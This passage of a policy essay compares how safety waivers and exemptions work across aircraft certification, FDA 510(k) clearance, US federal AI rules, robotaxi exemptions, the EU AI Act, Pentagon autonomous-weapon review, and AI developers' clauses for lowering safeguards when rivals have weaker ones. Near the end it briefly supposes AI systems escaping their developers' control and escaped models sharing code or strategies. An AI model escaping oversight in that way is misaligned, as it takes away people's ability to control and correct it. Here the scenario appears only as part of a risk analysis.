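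The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, with a redesigned anti-ice system and updates to its flight-control software and crew alerts (FAA, 2026). The exemption would have expired two months earlier, in May. Calhoun had told Duckworth he was "very confident" of a fix before 2026, according to The Chronicle's *Under pressure, Boeing drops request for 737 MAX 7 safety exemption*. If the fix wasn't ready when the exemption expired, the FAA would have had to choose between extending it and grounding MAX 7s already carrying passengers. Certification came more than two years after Boeing withdrew its request, but the anti-ice system was only one of several items under review, so it's unclear how much of that delay the exemption would have prevented.

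### Clearing a device because it resembles another

Boeing's comparison with aircraft already in service would be normal in American medical device regulation. Manufacturers bring most devices that need review to market by showing that the devices resemble ones already sold.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. The riskiest devices, including many implants, are in Class III and are supposed to go through *premarket approval*, in which the manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical data. Most other devices that need review go through the *510(k)* route, in which the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the *predicate*. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology is different,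 the manufacturer must also show that it is as safe and effective and that the difference doesn't raise new kinds of safety questions.

The predicate, the existing device to which a new one is compared, may never have gone through a full review. In 1976 Congress gave the FDA authority to review devices before sale, and devices already on the market could serve as predicates. A manufacturer can therefore prove that its device is as safe as a predicate whose own safety no one has established.

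The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government on health, to review the 510(k) route. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the institute's committee concluded that 510(k) clearance, with some exceptions, doesn't determine whether a device is safe or effective, and that no adjustment could make it do so while the standard remained substantial equivalence. The committee recommended replacing the route but stressed that it wasn't calling the devices on the market unsafe. The FDA replied that it should improve the route rather than eliminate it.

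### Do cleared devices fail more often?

The same year, Diana Zuckerman and colleagues examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA put in its most serious category, for devices with a reasonable chance of causing serious injury or death. The systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports that 80 of them (71%) involved devices cleared through 510(k) and another eight involved devices exempt from review.

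The obvious objection is that nearly all devices come through 510(k). The same review gives figures from the Government Accountability Office for 2003 to 2007, which imply about 12,100 clearances and only about 170 original premarket approvals. On those figures 510(k) supplied about 99% of new devices and 71% of the most serious recalls, so its devices were recalled less often than their numbers would suggest. (Including approved changes to existing premarket-approval devices lowers the 99% to about 94%.)

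*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* followed devices that the FDA cleared or approved between 2008 and 2017. Nine years after authorisation, 0.9% of 510(k) devices had had the most serious kind of recall, compared with 5.8% of devices that went through premarket approval, the stricter process. Adjusted for follow-up time, the rate was about seven times as high for the premarket-approval devices.

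Premarket approval, the stricter route, handles pacemakers and heart valves, which are more likely to kill someone when they fail, so the figures don't mean that stricter review makes devices worse. Neither set of figures shows what would have happened if the same device had gone through the other route. Probably the most useful finding in Zuckerman's study is that 13 of the 80 recalled 510(k) devices (16%) belonged to Class III, although Class III made up only about 2% of clearances in the overlapping period. The FDA had allowed some older types of high-risk device to keep using 510(k) until it wrote rules requiring full approval. Those devices clearly carried more risk than the rest. Zuckerman's team suggested that premarket approval might have revealed some of the problems sooner, but the trials it requires are often too small to detect a rare malfunction.

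### How small differences add up

Once the FDA clears a device, another manufacturer can use it as a predicate for a new device. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes a cycle of clearances, each for a device with slightly different technology or a different use in the body, that gradually changes the product. The paper links this cycle to some well-known failures, including metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical meshes.

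Suppose reviewers accept a new implant as equivalent if it lasts at least 95% as long as its predicate, the earlier implant it is compared with. (This rule is invented and simpler than the FDA's.) If each new implant uses the previous one as its predicate and just meets the limit, the tenth lasts only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, as long as the original. Every reviewer was right that the difference was small, but nobody compared the tenth implant with the original. If reviewers had compared each implant with the original, they would have rejected any that fell more than 5% short of it.

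Manufacturers choose their own predicates, and one that wants to make a cheaper implant can look for the weakest legal predicate. Quality can therefore decline along a chain of predicates more easily than it would if gains and losses were equally common and tended to cancel out. Testing each step separately can also miss a decline that a single comparison with the original would reveal, because a study large enough to detect a 40% drop in durability may be too small to detect a 5% drop.

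Surgical meshes, which support weak tissue, show how long these chains can get. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced them through the FDA's public records and found eleven meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Mersilene Mesh had the most, with 183. It had been on sale before 1976, so the FDA's site had no information about its safety or effectiveness. For the three meshes with a public summary, the manufacturers claimed to have done laboratory tests but gave no details, and none presented clinical data. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more than it published, but an outsider couldn't check what the later meshes were equivalent to.

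Faults can also pass down a chain of predicates. In "Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations" (JAMA, 2023), Kushal Kadakia and colleagues looked for the predicates of 156 devices that had come through 510(k) and had a recall of the most serious kind between 2017 and 2021. They found predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those 127 (44%) had used one that also had such a recall. Devices authorised using predicates with such recalls were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have one later themselves.

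Some of that association may come from the type of product. A pump usually has another pump as its predicate, and if pumps are hard to make safely, both may fail without one inheriting its fault from the other. A manufacturer may also have corrected the old fault in the new device. But the law generally disqualifies a predicate only if the FDA or a court has forced it off the market, and most recalls are voluntary. A manufacturer can therefore rely on equivalence to a device whose own maker has recalled it, which is hard to defend unless someone checks that the new device lacks the fault. (An AI developer that relies on tests of an earlier model needs the same check.)

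The aviation rule is better in one respect, because the FAA has to consider a change together with all relevant earlier changes. The Shuttle managers failed to make this comparison. The rule isn't enough by itself, since the foreign and American experts still found that the MAX's certification process had neglected cumulative effects.

### Does a lighter route free scrutiny for novel products?

Regulators defend these routes as a way to use limited expertise where it is most useful. If a new syringe differs from an old one only in the shape of its handle, a clinical trial would reveal little and delay a useful product. From 2003 to 2007, the FDA reviewed 13,199 submissions for Class I and II devices through 510(k) and 217 original applications for premarket approval. Requiring premarket approval for all of them would have multiplied the number of full reviews by about 60. Reviews would probably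 have become more superficial, and some manufacturers would have stopped improving their products.

Most cleared devices also seem to cause no serious trouble. Of 3,194 plastic surgery devices in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, 197 had a recall, and only 11 had the most serious kind. Recalls are an imperfect measure, because a device can injure people for years before anyone recalls it, but these figures don't support a full FDA review of every device.

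The defence works only if reviewers can tell which products are novel. With the MAX, the part that most needed scrutiny was new software in an aircraft that Boeing presented as familiar. An applicant that wants the lighter route has an incentive to emphasise similarities, and the reviewer has to find the important difference before doing the detailed work that would reveal it. The defence also assumes that reviewers will spend the time saved on products such as syringes on those that need more scrutiny, such as heart valves, but neither route guarantees this.

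Saving effort justifies a lighter review for products that closely resemble one with a good record. It doesn't justify using a recalled or untested product as the standard, or letting high-risk devices through because the FDA hasn't yet written the rule that would stop them. It also doesn't justify comparing each product only with the last one, since comparing it with a fixed standard as well would usually take little extra work. If these practices ended, equivalence would be a reasonable basis for releasing many products, though applicants would sometimes have to test the old product as well as the new one.

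## Waivers and emergency exceptions in government rules on AI

When a government agency wants to use an AI system, the official who can waive the safety rules may be on its own staff, whereas Boeing had to ask an outside regulator for an exemption.

### The waiver for US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that supervises US federal agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), governs how those agencies use AI outside national security systems. The memorandum's safety gate applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. If a benefits agency stops payments mainly because an AI program flagged a claim as fraudulent, that program is high-impact.

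An agency must test a high-impact AI system before deploying it, assess its likely effects, and have someone who didn't help develop the system review the assessment. The agency must also monitor the system, train the staff who use it, and give people a way to appeal, among other things. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were doing this, and had to stop using any high-impact system that didn't comply.

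Each agency's Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of these requirements for a particular system and can't delegate the decision. The officer must first find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its setting, that meeting the requirement would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground covers safeguards that would themselves do harm, for instance if testing a hospital's alarm system meant leaving patients unmonitored. The second allows a waiver even when the safeguard would have worked.

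The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, with the evidence for it, and keep a central record. The agency must publish a summary as far as the law allows. The officer can revoke a waiver at any time, and must reassess it if the system or its setting changes significantly.

The conditions for this waiver are stricter than those NASA's managers faced, but OMB doesn't have to approve it. The waiver also has no end date, so an officer can keep it going indefinitely by certifying it every year. The same officer's duties include promoting AI use in the agency, a milder version of the conflict between safety and schedule at NASA.

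The Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued under the Biden administration, had the same waiver test, word for word, as the 2025 memo. It also let agencies ask OMB for one extension of up to a year if they explained how they would limit the risk in the meantime and eventually comply. The 2025 memo dropped the extensions and added an exemption for pilot programmes "of limited scale and duration", which the Chief AI Officer must certify.

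The 2025 memo made a bigger change to how agencies decide that a system isn't covered by the rules and so needs no waiver. Both memos list purposes, such as identifying criminal suspects or diagnosing patients, for which they presume that AI is covered. Under the 2024 memo, only the Chief AI Officer could decide that a system on the list wasn't covered. The officer had to document a risk assessment and report the decision to OMB within 30 days, so reclassifying a system took about as much work as waiving a requirement. Under the 2025 memo, any "appropriate agency official" can make the decision and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer can overrule the decision, but OMB sees it only on request.

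### What agencies did at the deadline

FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that most agencies' inventories of AI systems didn't mention waivers. The Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver in use, which covered the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had labelled the tool as not high-impact, and tools with that label don't need a waiver.

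Other systems stopped being subject to the requirements because agencies reclassified or retired them. The Department of Energy relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact systems, but it retired four others or moved them back to "pre-deployment", where the requirements didn't apply. The State Department retired one system it had been piloting.

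Some agencies kept using systems that hadn't met every requirement. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed no completed independent review. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update. Homeland Security agents were using an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by matching their faces against a database.

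### Did the strict waiver push agencies elsewhere?

Relabelling may have taken the place of waivers. A waiver requires a risk assessment, a senior official's decision, a report to the White House and a public explanation, while relabelling requires only a written note from a less senior official. An agency that weighs burdens like the developers in the earlier model would probably choose the least burdensome route likely to succeed.

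The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires details of safeguards only for high-impact systems that are fully deployed, so an agency that moves a system back to pre-deployment no longer has to report them. The office's memorandum M-25-21 calls for public summaries of both "determinations" and waivers, but the guidance sets a procedure and a deadline only for waivers. An agency that keeps a system out of its public inventory must still publish how many requirements it has waived for that system.

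The same events also have more innocent explanations. An office assistant that drafts emails is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, so the Department of Energy may have corrected a label that was too cautious. Moving an unready system back to pre-deployment is what a gate is supposed to achieve, provided that staff really stop relying on the system. Agencies may also have needed few waivers because most of the requirements weren't hard to meet. Some agencies apparently missed the deadline without any visible penalty, which takes less effort than getting a waiver or changing a label.

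Later government-wide figures don't settle whether relabelling was widespread. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, of which 12% were high-impact, down from roughly 16% in the equivalent categories for 2024, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. But the total grew by nearly 70%, so the number of high-impact uses rose from about 340 to 430. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, mostly because it began including research. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be nearly 14%.

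Agencies also listed 110 uses that the memo presumes are high-impact but that officials decided were not. If all 110 decisions were wrong, the true share of high-impact uses would be about 15%. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified these decisions by saying the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. She called that definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, said it would be much easier to tell whether a system was part of the decision-making process at all.

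Friedler's criticism seems right for the fraud program above. If a caseworker has to approve each stopped payment but almost always agrees with the program, two honest officials could disagree about whether its score is the principal basis. The 2024 memo also used the phrase "principal basis", but it made a senior official answer for the decision. The best way to find out whether agencies are avoiding the waiver would be for an independent reviewer to check a sample of the 110 decisions for which safeguards each system lacked when it was relabelled.

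### Vehicles without steering wheels

Federal safety standards for cars are written for vehicles with a human driver, who needs mirrors, windscreen wipers and a brake pedal. A robotaxi without a steering wheel may not meet them. Its manufacturer can apply to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for an exemption under Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations.

NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* (2026) lists four grounds for an exemption. A manufacturer that makes fewer than 10,000 vehicles a year can claim economic hardship and get up to three years. The other three grounds are a new safety feature, a low-emission vehicle, and a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. Each allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest, and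 it must publish the application, take comments and give its reasons.

The time limit applies only to making the vehicles, so those already built can stay on the road under the exemption's terms. If the manufacturer applies for renewal at least 60 days before the exemption expires, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides.

On 30 July 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, the first such exemption for a self-driving passenger vehicle with no manual controls. Zoox had at first certified its vehicle as meeting the standards itself, as American manufacturers normally do, and NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022. According to Just Auto, the agency in effect closed that investigation when it granted Zoox an earlier exemption, on condition that the company remove or cover any claim that the vehicles met every standard.

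The finding of equal safety in the 2026 exemption is narrow because no federal standard sets how well driving software must drive. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) reports that NHTSA wrote it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption. The exemption review therefore compares the vehicle with one that has mirrors and pedals, while most of the new risk probably comes from the software.

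NHTSA can still set conditions on the driving itself when it grants an exemption. Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times, keep its vehicles out of bad weather and refuse unaccompanied children under eight, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* (2026). It must also report events such as lane departures every month and be able to halt the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger. A car with the same software but an ordinary steering wheel might meet every standard without an exemption, and it would then get less scrutiny than the exempted car because these conditions wouldn't apply.

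The cap on numbers limits the harm from a mistake, but it has to be high enough for the fleet to produce useful evidence. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million vehicle miles. By the formula used for Boeing's anti-ice system, a fleet would have to cover 250 million miles without a death to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. If each robotaxi drove 50,000 miles a year (an assumed figure), the 105 vehicles in Zoox's demonstration fleet would need almost 48 years to cover that distance, while the full 5,000 would need one year. Less serious crashes are more common and would allow an earlier comparison, but no company could use a small trial to prove that its vehicles are as safe on fatal crashes.

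NHTSA has also made exemptions easier to use. In 2025 NHTSA acknowledged that critics had "rightly" faulted the process for taking years.

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced the Zoox decision along with a new rule that lets an exemption cover vehicles built before the exemption was granted. The agency also plans to rewrite many of the standards that assume a driver, after which individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary". That would replace exemptions for individual companies with amended standards for all of them. The change would be easier to justify if NHTSA first finished its planned performance standards for driving software, but it has only begun a three-year project to help develop them.

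### Using a system before its assessment in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a *conformity assessment* before a high-risk AI system goes on the market or into use. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the check itself.

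Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets a national market surveillance authority, which monitors products on sale, authorise a particular system for a limited period while its assessment is still under way. The reasons must be exceptional, such as public security, protecting people's lives and health, or protecting key infrastructure. The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so Article 46 delays only the formal proof. It is less clear how an authority could be confident of that conclusion without the finished assessment.

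The authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states. If any of them objects within 15 days, the Commission consults the country concerned and can have the authorisation withdrawn. None of the American waivers described here gives outsiders a comparable power to reverse the decision.

In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities can start using a system first and request authorisation during or after its use. If the request fails, they must stop at once and discard the results. Because they would lose what they gained, they have less reason to start early just to make refusal harder. But discarding the results can't undo actions already taken because of them, such as a search of someone's home after a false match.

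Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts some systems from high-risk status even though their use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A system qualifies if it poses no significant risk and does one of four limited kinds of work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human's assessment. Software that sorts job applications by vacancy might qualify, but software that scores the applicants would not, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

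The provider makes this decision itself, documents it and, under the Act as adopted, registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can demand the documents and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. The EU leaves the first decision to a party with a more direct financial interest than M-25-21 does, but sets clearer limits and penalizes abuse. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so it's too early to judge whether companies will prefer Article 6(3) to Article 46.

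### Urgent military need

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires a *senior review* of certain weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development. Before the military fields it, the weapon needs a second approval from the vice chairman, one of the same under secretaries and a third under secretary. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or mission requires another review.

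The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of these review requirements, but not the legal review, "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. The argument for it is that wrongly blocking a system in wartime can also kill people, and that two rounds of approval by senior officials may take too long during an attack. The Deputy Secretary does at least outrank the under secretaries who would otherwise decide.

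Outsiders can't tell how often the Pentagon has waived the review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense notes that this could mean either that no weapon had met the criteria for review or that those that did had received waivers. A yearly count of waivers would show which was true, even without any details of the weapons.

Many weapons need neither a review nor a waiver. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons. It also exempts autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attack under an operator's supervision, if they target objects, not people. Officials must document that a weapon falls into an exempt category. Whether a weapon needs review therefore depends on definitions, and in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) identifies the lack of an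 agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap.

Pressure on the review is likely to grow. Unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 says future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official said a human is always involved in critical decisions.

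The department has made approvals easier in other areas. Its head, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy memorandum in January 2026 that provided for a board that could waive requirements not set by statute. The senior review is department policy, so the board could in principle waive it, though it's unclear whether anyone intends that.

In September Hegseth signed a separate memo on defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that an official who rejects a request must now sign an explanation, and that commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the system. When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals. M-25-21 instead requires a written justification from the official who sets a safeguard aside. Making refusals harder is reasonable when the main danger is a drone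 that nobody shoots down, but for a weapon whose own mistakes could kill civilians, it would give a busy official a reason to approve doubtful cases.

### The four compared

| | M-25-21 waiver | Part 555 exemption | AI Act, Article 46 | Directive 3000.09 waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A safeguard would raise overall risk or block critical operations | One of four grounds, such as equal overall safety | Exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting life | Urgent military need |
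| Grantor | The agency's own Chief AI Officer | NHTSA | National market surveillance authority | Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| Time limit | None, but yearly certification | Two or three years of production, renewable | Until the assessment is finished | None stated |
| Publicity | Public summary, with legal exceptions | Application, comments and decision published | Commission and member states informed | None required |
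| What cannot be waived | Other laws, but no safeguard in the memo is protected | The public-interest finding | The Act's substantive requirements | The legal review |
| How to avoid needing it | Find the system not high-impact, or run it as a pilot | Certify the vehicle as compliant | Find the system not high-risk under Article 6(3) | Find that the weapon is in an exempt category |

In all four systems, the organisation that wants to use or sell the product is also the first to decide whether it needs an exception. Stricter waiver conditions don't affect an organisation that decides it doesn't need a waiver, unless someone checks that decision, as NHTSA did when it investigated Zoox's claim to meet the standards.

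## Clauses that lower safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones

Several AI developers have reserved the right, in their safety frameworks, to lower their own safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. A carmaker can't get an exemption from NHTSA with the similar argument that a rival sells a more dangerous car.

These clauses rely on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to some baseline, rather than absolute risk, which is the total. A model that helps people make a pathogen may add a lot of risk compared with a world without AI, but very little compared with a world where a rival's model already gives the same help.

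Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Other industries also use marginal risk, but rarely with a competitor as the baseline. The nearest parallel in product certification is a medical device maker choosing a weak predicate (the existing device to which a new one is compared), though the FDA still has to agree.

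### Anthropic's pause commitment since 2023

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company said the policy implicitly required it to pause training if "our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", and only in consultation with governments. The example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help with the defence.

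Version 2.0, in October 2024, had a much broader clause, which no longer required an emergency or prior consultation with governments. It applied if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

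Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contains the same clause. Its opening describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, reversed the policy's structure. It separates the plans Anthropic will follow regardless of what its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to alone. The unconditional plans include maintaining or strengthening its current protections against models helping with known chemical and biological weapons. The promises to delay a model depend on what rivals do and apply only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of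 2018 to 2024, into one.

| | All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | At least one has weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | The same |
| A rival is level or close behind | Delay until Anthropic matches its rivals' safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The promise in the top row lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the bottom right cell, Anthropic has no need of a competitor clause, because no rule requires it to wait. A single careless rival at the frontier is enough to put it there, since the promise to match competitors applies only if all of them have strong safeguards. (If a rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a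 delay.)

The 2024 clause gave Anthropic a reason to keep its safeguards when it was unsure about a rival's model, but version 3.0 lets it proceed despite such doubt. Its promise to delay now applies only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has better procedures for arguments based on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what rivals already contribute. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the Risk Report that makes it. Otherwise the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the report. It has to compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its rivals and list what the company did to encourage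 regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small.

According to Anthropic (2026), readers complained that parts of version 3.0 were unclear, and version 3.1 clarified in April that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The latest version found is 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as of 8 July. It keeps the same commitments about competitors and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases they don't cover, which states an intent but doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything.

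Version 3.4 also redefines "highly capable". A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. If automation only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the model doesn't qualify on the second ground. The definition determines when the promises to delay begin, so changing it can matter as much as changing the promises. The changelog sometimes omits such changes. Its entry for version 2.0 describes eleven notable changes but not the competitor clause.

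### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had no competitor clause. Version 2, from April 2025, has one for cases where another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability if it meets all of these conditions:

- It can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
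- It judges that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.
- It shares information to validate that claim.

OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's of 2024, which didn't require Anthropic to stay ahead of the rival or to prove anything about the rival. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. The words "develop or release" are odd, because a model that a rival keeps in its data centre doesn't help outsiders unless somebody steals it.

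OpenAI can also take rivals into account without meeting any of these conditions. When its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides in an ordinary review whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", which it assesses from public evidence about other developers' models. If SAG gave this factor a lot of weight, it could accept weaker safeguards without OpenAI using the clause or announcing an adjustment. The effect might still be visible in the reasoning that OpenAI promises to publish for major deployments.

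### Google DeepMind and Meta

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but the new version still states that some measures protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt them. The new version also lets DeepMind lower its recommended security for a model that is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

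The marginal argument is fairly convincing for security, which here means protecting the model itself from theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally good one is free to download. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to accept comparisons with open models for security, according to Williams and colleagues, but it is less clear whether it accepts them for safety.

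Under Meta's February 2025 framework, rivals' models can matter at an earlier stage, when the company decides how dangerous its own model is. A model reaches Meta's "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies release models on the same day, and either model could guide the same attack. If one model didn't exist, an attacker could use the other, so read literally, Meta's definition makes neither model critical. A company in this position doesn't have to lower its safeguards, because the strictest ones never applied. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

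They quoted both frameworks as they stood in October 2025, and either company may have changed its wording since.

### Has any developer used such a clause?

No developer appears to have publicly invoked such a clause. Williams and colleagues describe no case, and Anthropic's changelog lists none. OpenAI's own conditions would have required it to announce any adjustment. Anthropic wrote in February 2026, and again in July, that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen".

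Anthropic did change its rule, though, for the same reason it had included the clause. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new rule gave the company more freedom than the clause would have. To use the clause, Anthropic would have had to judge that a particular rival was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The new rule covers all future models and requires no such judgment.

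### Do a rival's weak safeguards make strong ones pointless?

The argument for a competitor clause runs roughly as follows:

1. A rival's model is as capable as ours.
2. Its safeguards are weaker.
3. Our safeguards therefore prevent little harm, because people can get the same help from the rival.
4. So lowering ours adds no meaningful risk.

The conclusion depends on all four steps, so a developer that is 80% confident of each step, given the ones before it, should be about 41% confident of the conclusion (0.8⁴).

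The developer first has to know how capable the rival's model is, and developers struggle to judge this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied a stronger set of protections, called ASL-3, before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, the evidence is often a press release or test results that may exaggerate performance or not be comparable with the developer's own tests.

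Safeguards are even harder to compare. Companies keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and outside testing doesn't reveal them all. For example, if a rival bans suspicious accounts within minutes, a tester who sends a few harmful requests might see only that the model answered them. Williams and colleagues also point out that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring their own safeguards. A developer under commercial pressure has a reason to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitors', so errors in the comparison probably won't cancel out.

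Developers could reduce the uncertainty by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot. Openly downloadable models are also easier to assess, because anyone can run them for as long as they like.

Even if the rival's model is as capable as ours and has no safeguards, our safeguards may still prevent harm, because some attackers won't know that the rival's model can help them or won't find it easy to switch. An open model may need expensive hardware and some technical skill to run, whereas a popular chatbot needs only an account. Suppose 100 people ask our model for help with an attack and our safeguards stop 90. If all 90 go to the rival, the safeguards have prevented nothing. If a third of them give up instead, removing the safeguards would allow 30 more attacks. The third step of the argument therefore holds only if almost everyone switches.

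Attackers may also get more from two unprotected models than from one. One model might be better at finding a weakness in a computer system and the other at writing the program to exploit it. Williams and colleagues think it unlikely that a second "risky" model adds nothing, and they rate this as the weakest of the three conditions they examine for misuse. They also question the other two conditions, that attackers know about the rival's model and that they can easily switch to it.

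For accidents, the argument fails even if every attacker is well informed. Suppose a rival's model has 100 million users and seriously harms one in a million of them, or 100 people. If a developer with 400 million users adopts the same weak safeguards, its model harms another 400. Those people weren't looking for a dangerous model and wouldn't have gone to the rival to find one. Williams and colleagues give the examples of bad health advice, help with suicide and "AI psychosis". Most of these are outside OpenAI's clause, which covers only its three categories of severe harm, but a loss of control over an AI system could fall within it. If each careless developer independently has a 1% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of them does is almost 2% with two developers and 9.6% with ten. Escaped models might also exchange code or strategies, which would make the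 total harm greater than if each acted alone.

The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse when an equally capable model is well known, free and easy to run without safeguards. A developer might then reasonably conclude that refusing the same requests protects hardly anyone. That conclusion has much less support when a rival's model is available only through the rival's own service and nobody outside the company has measured its safeguards.

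The reasoning has a further problem even when the facts are right. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill without exposure at its mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable. An AI developer might be in a worse position than the mining companies. It would have recognised the risk, installed a safeguard and then weakened it because of a competitor, so it would find it hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. As with the mines, each developer can be right about its own marginal risk while all of them together cause a disaster that their safeguards would have prevented.

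### Ten small increases

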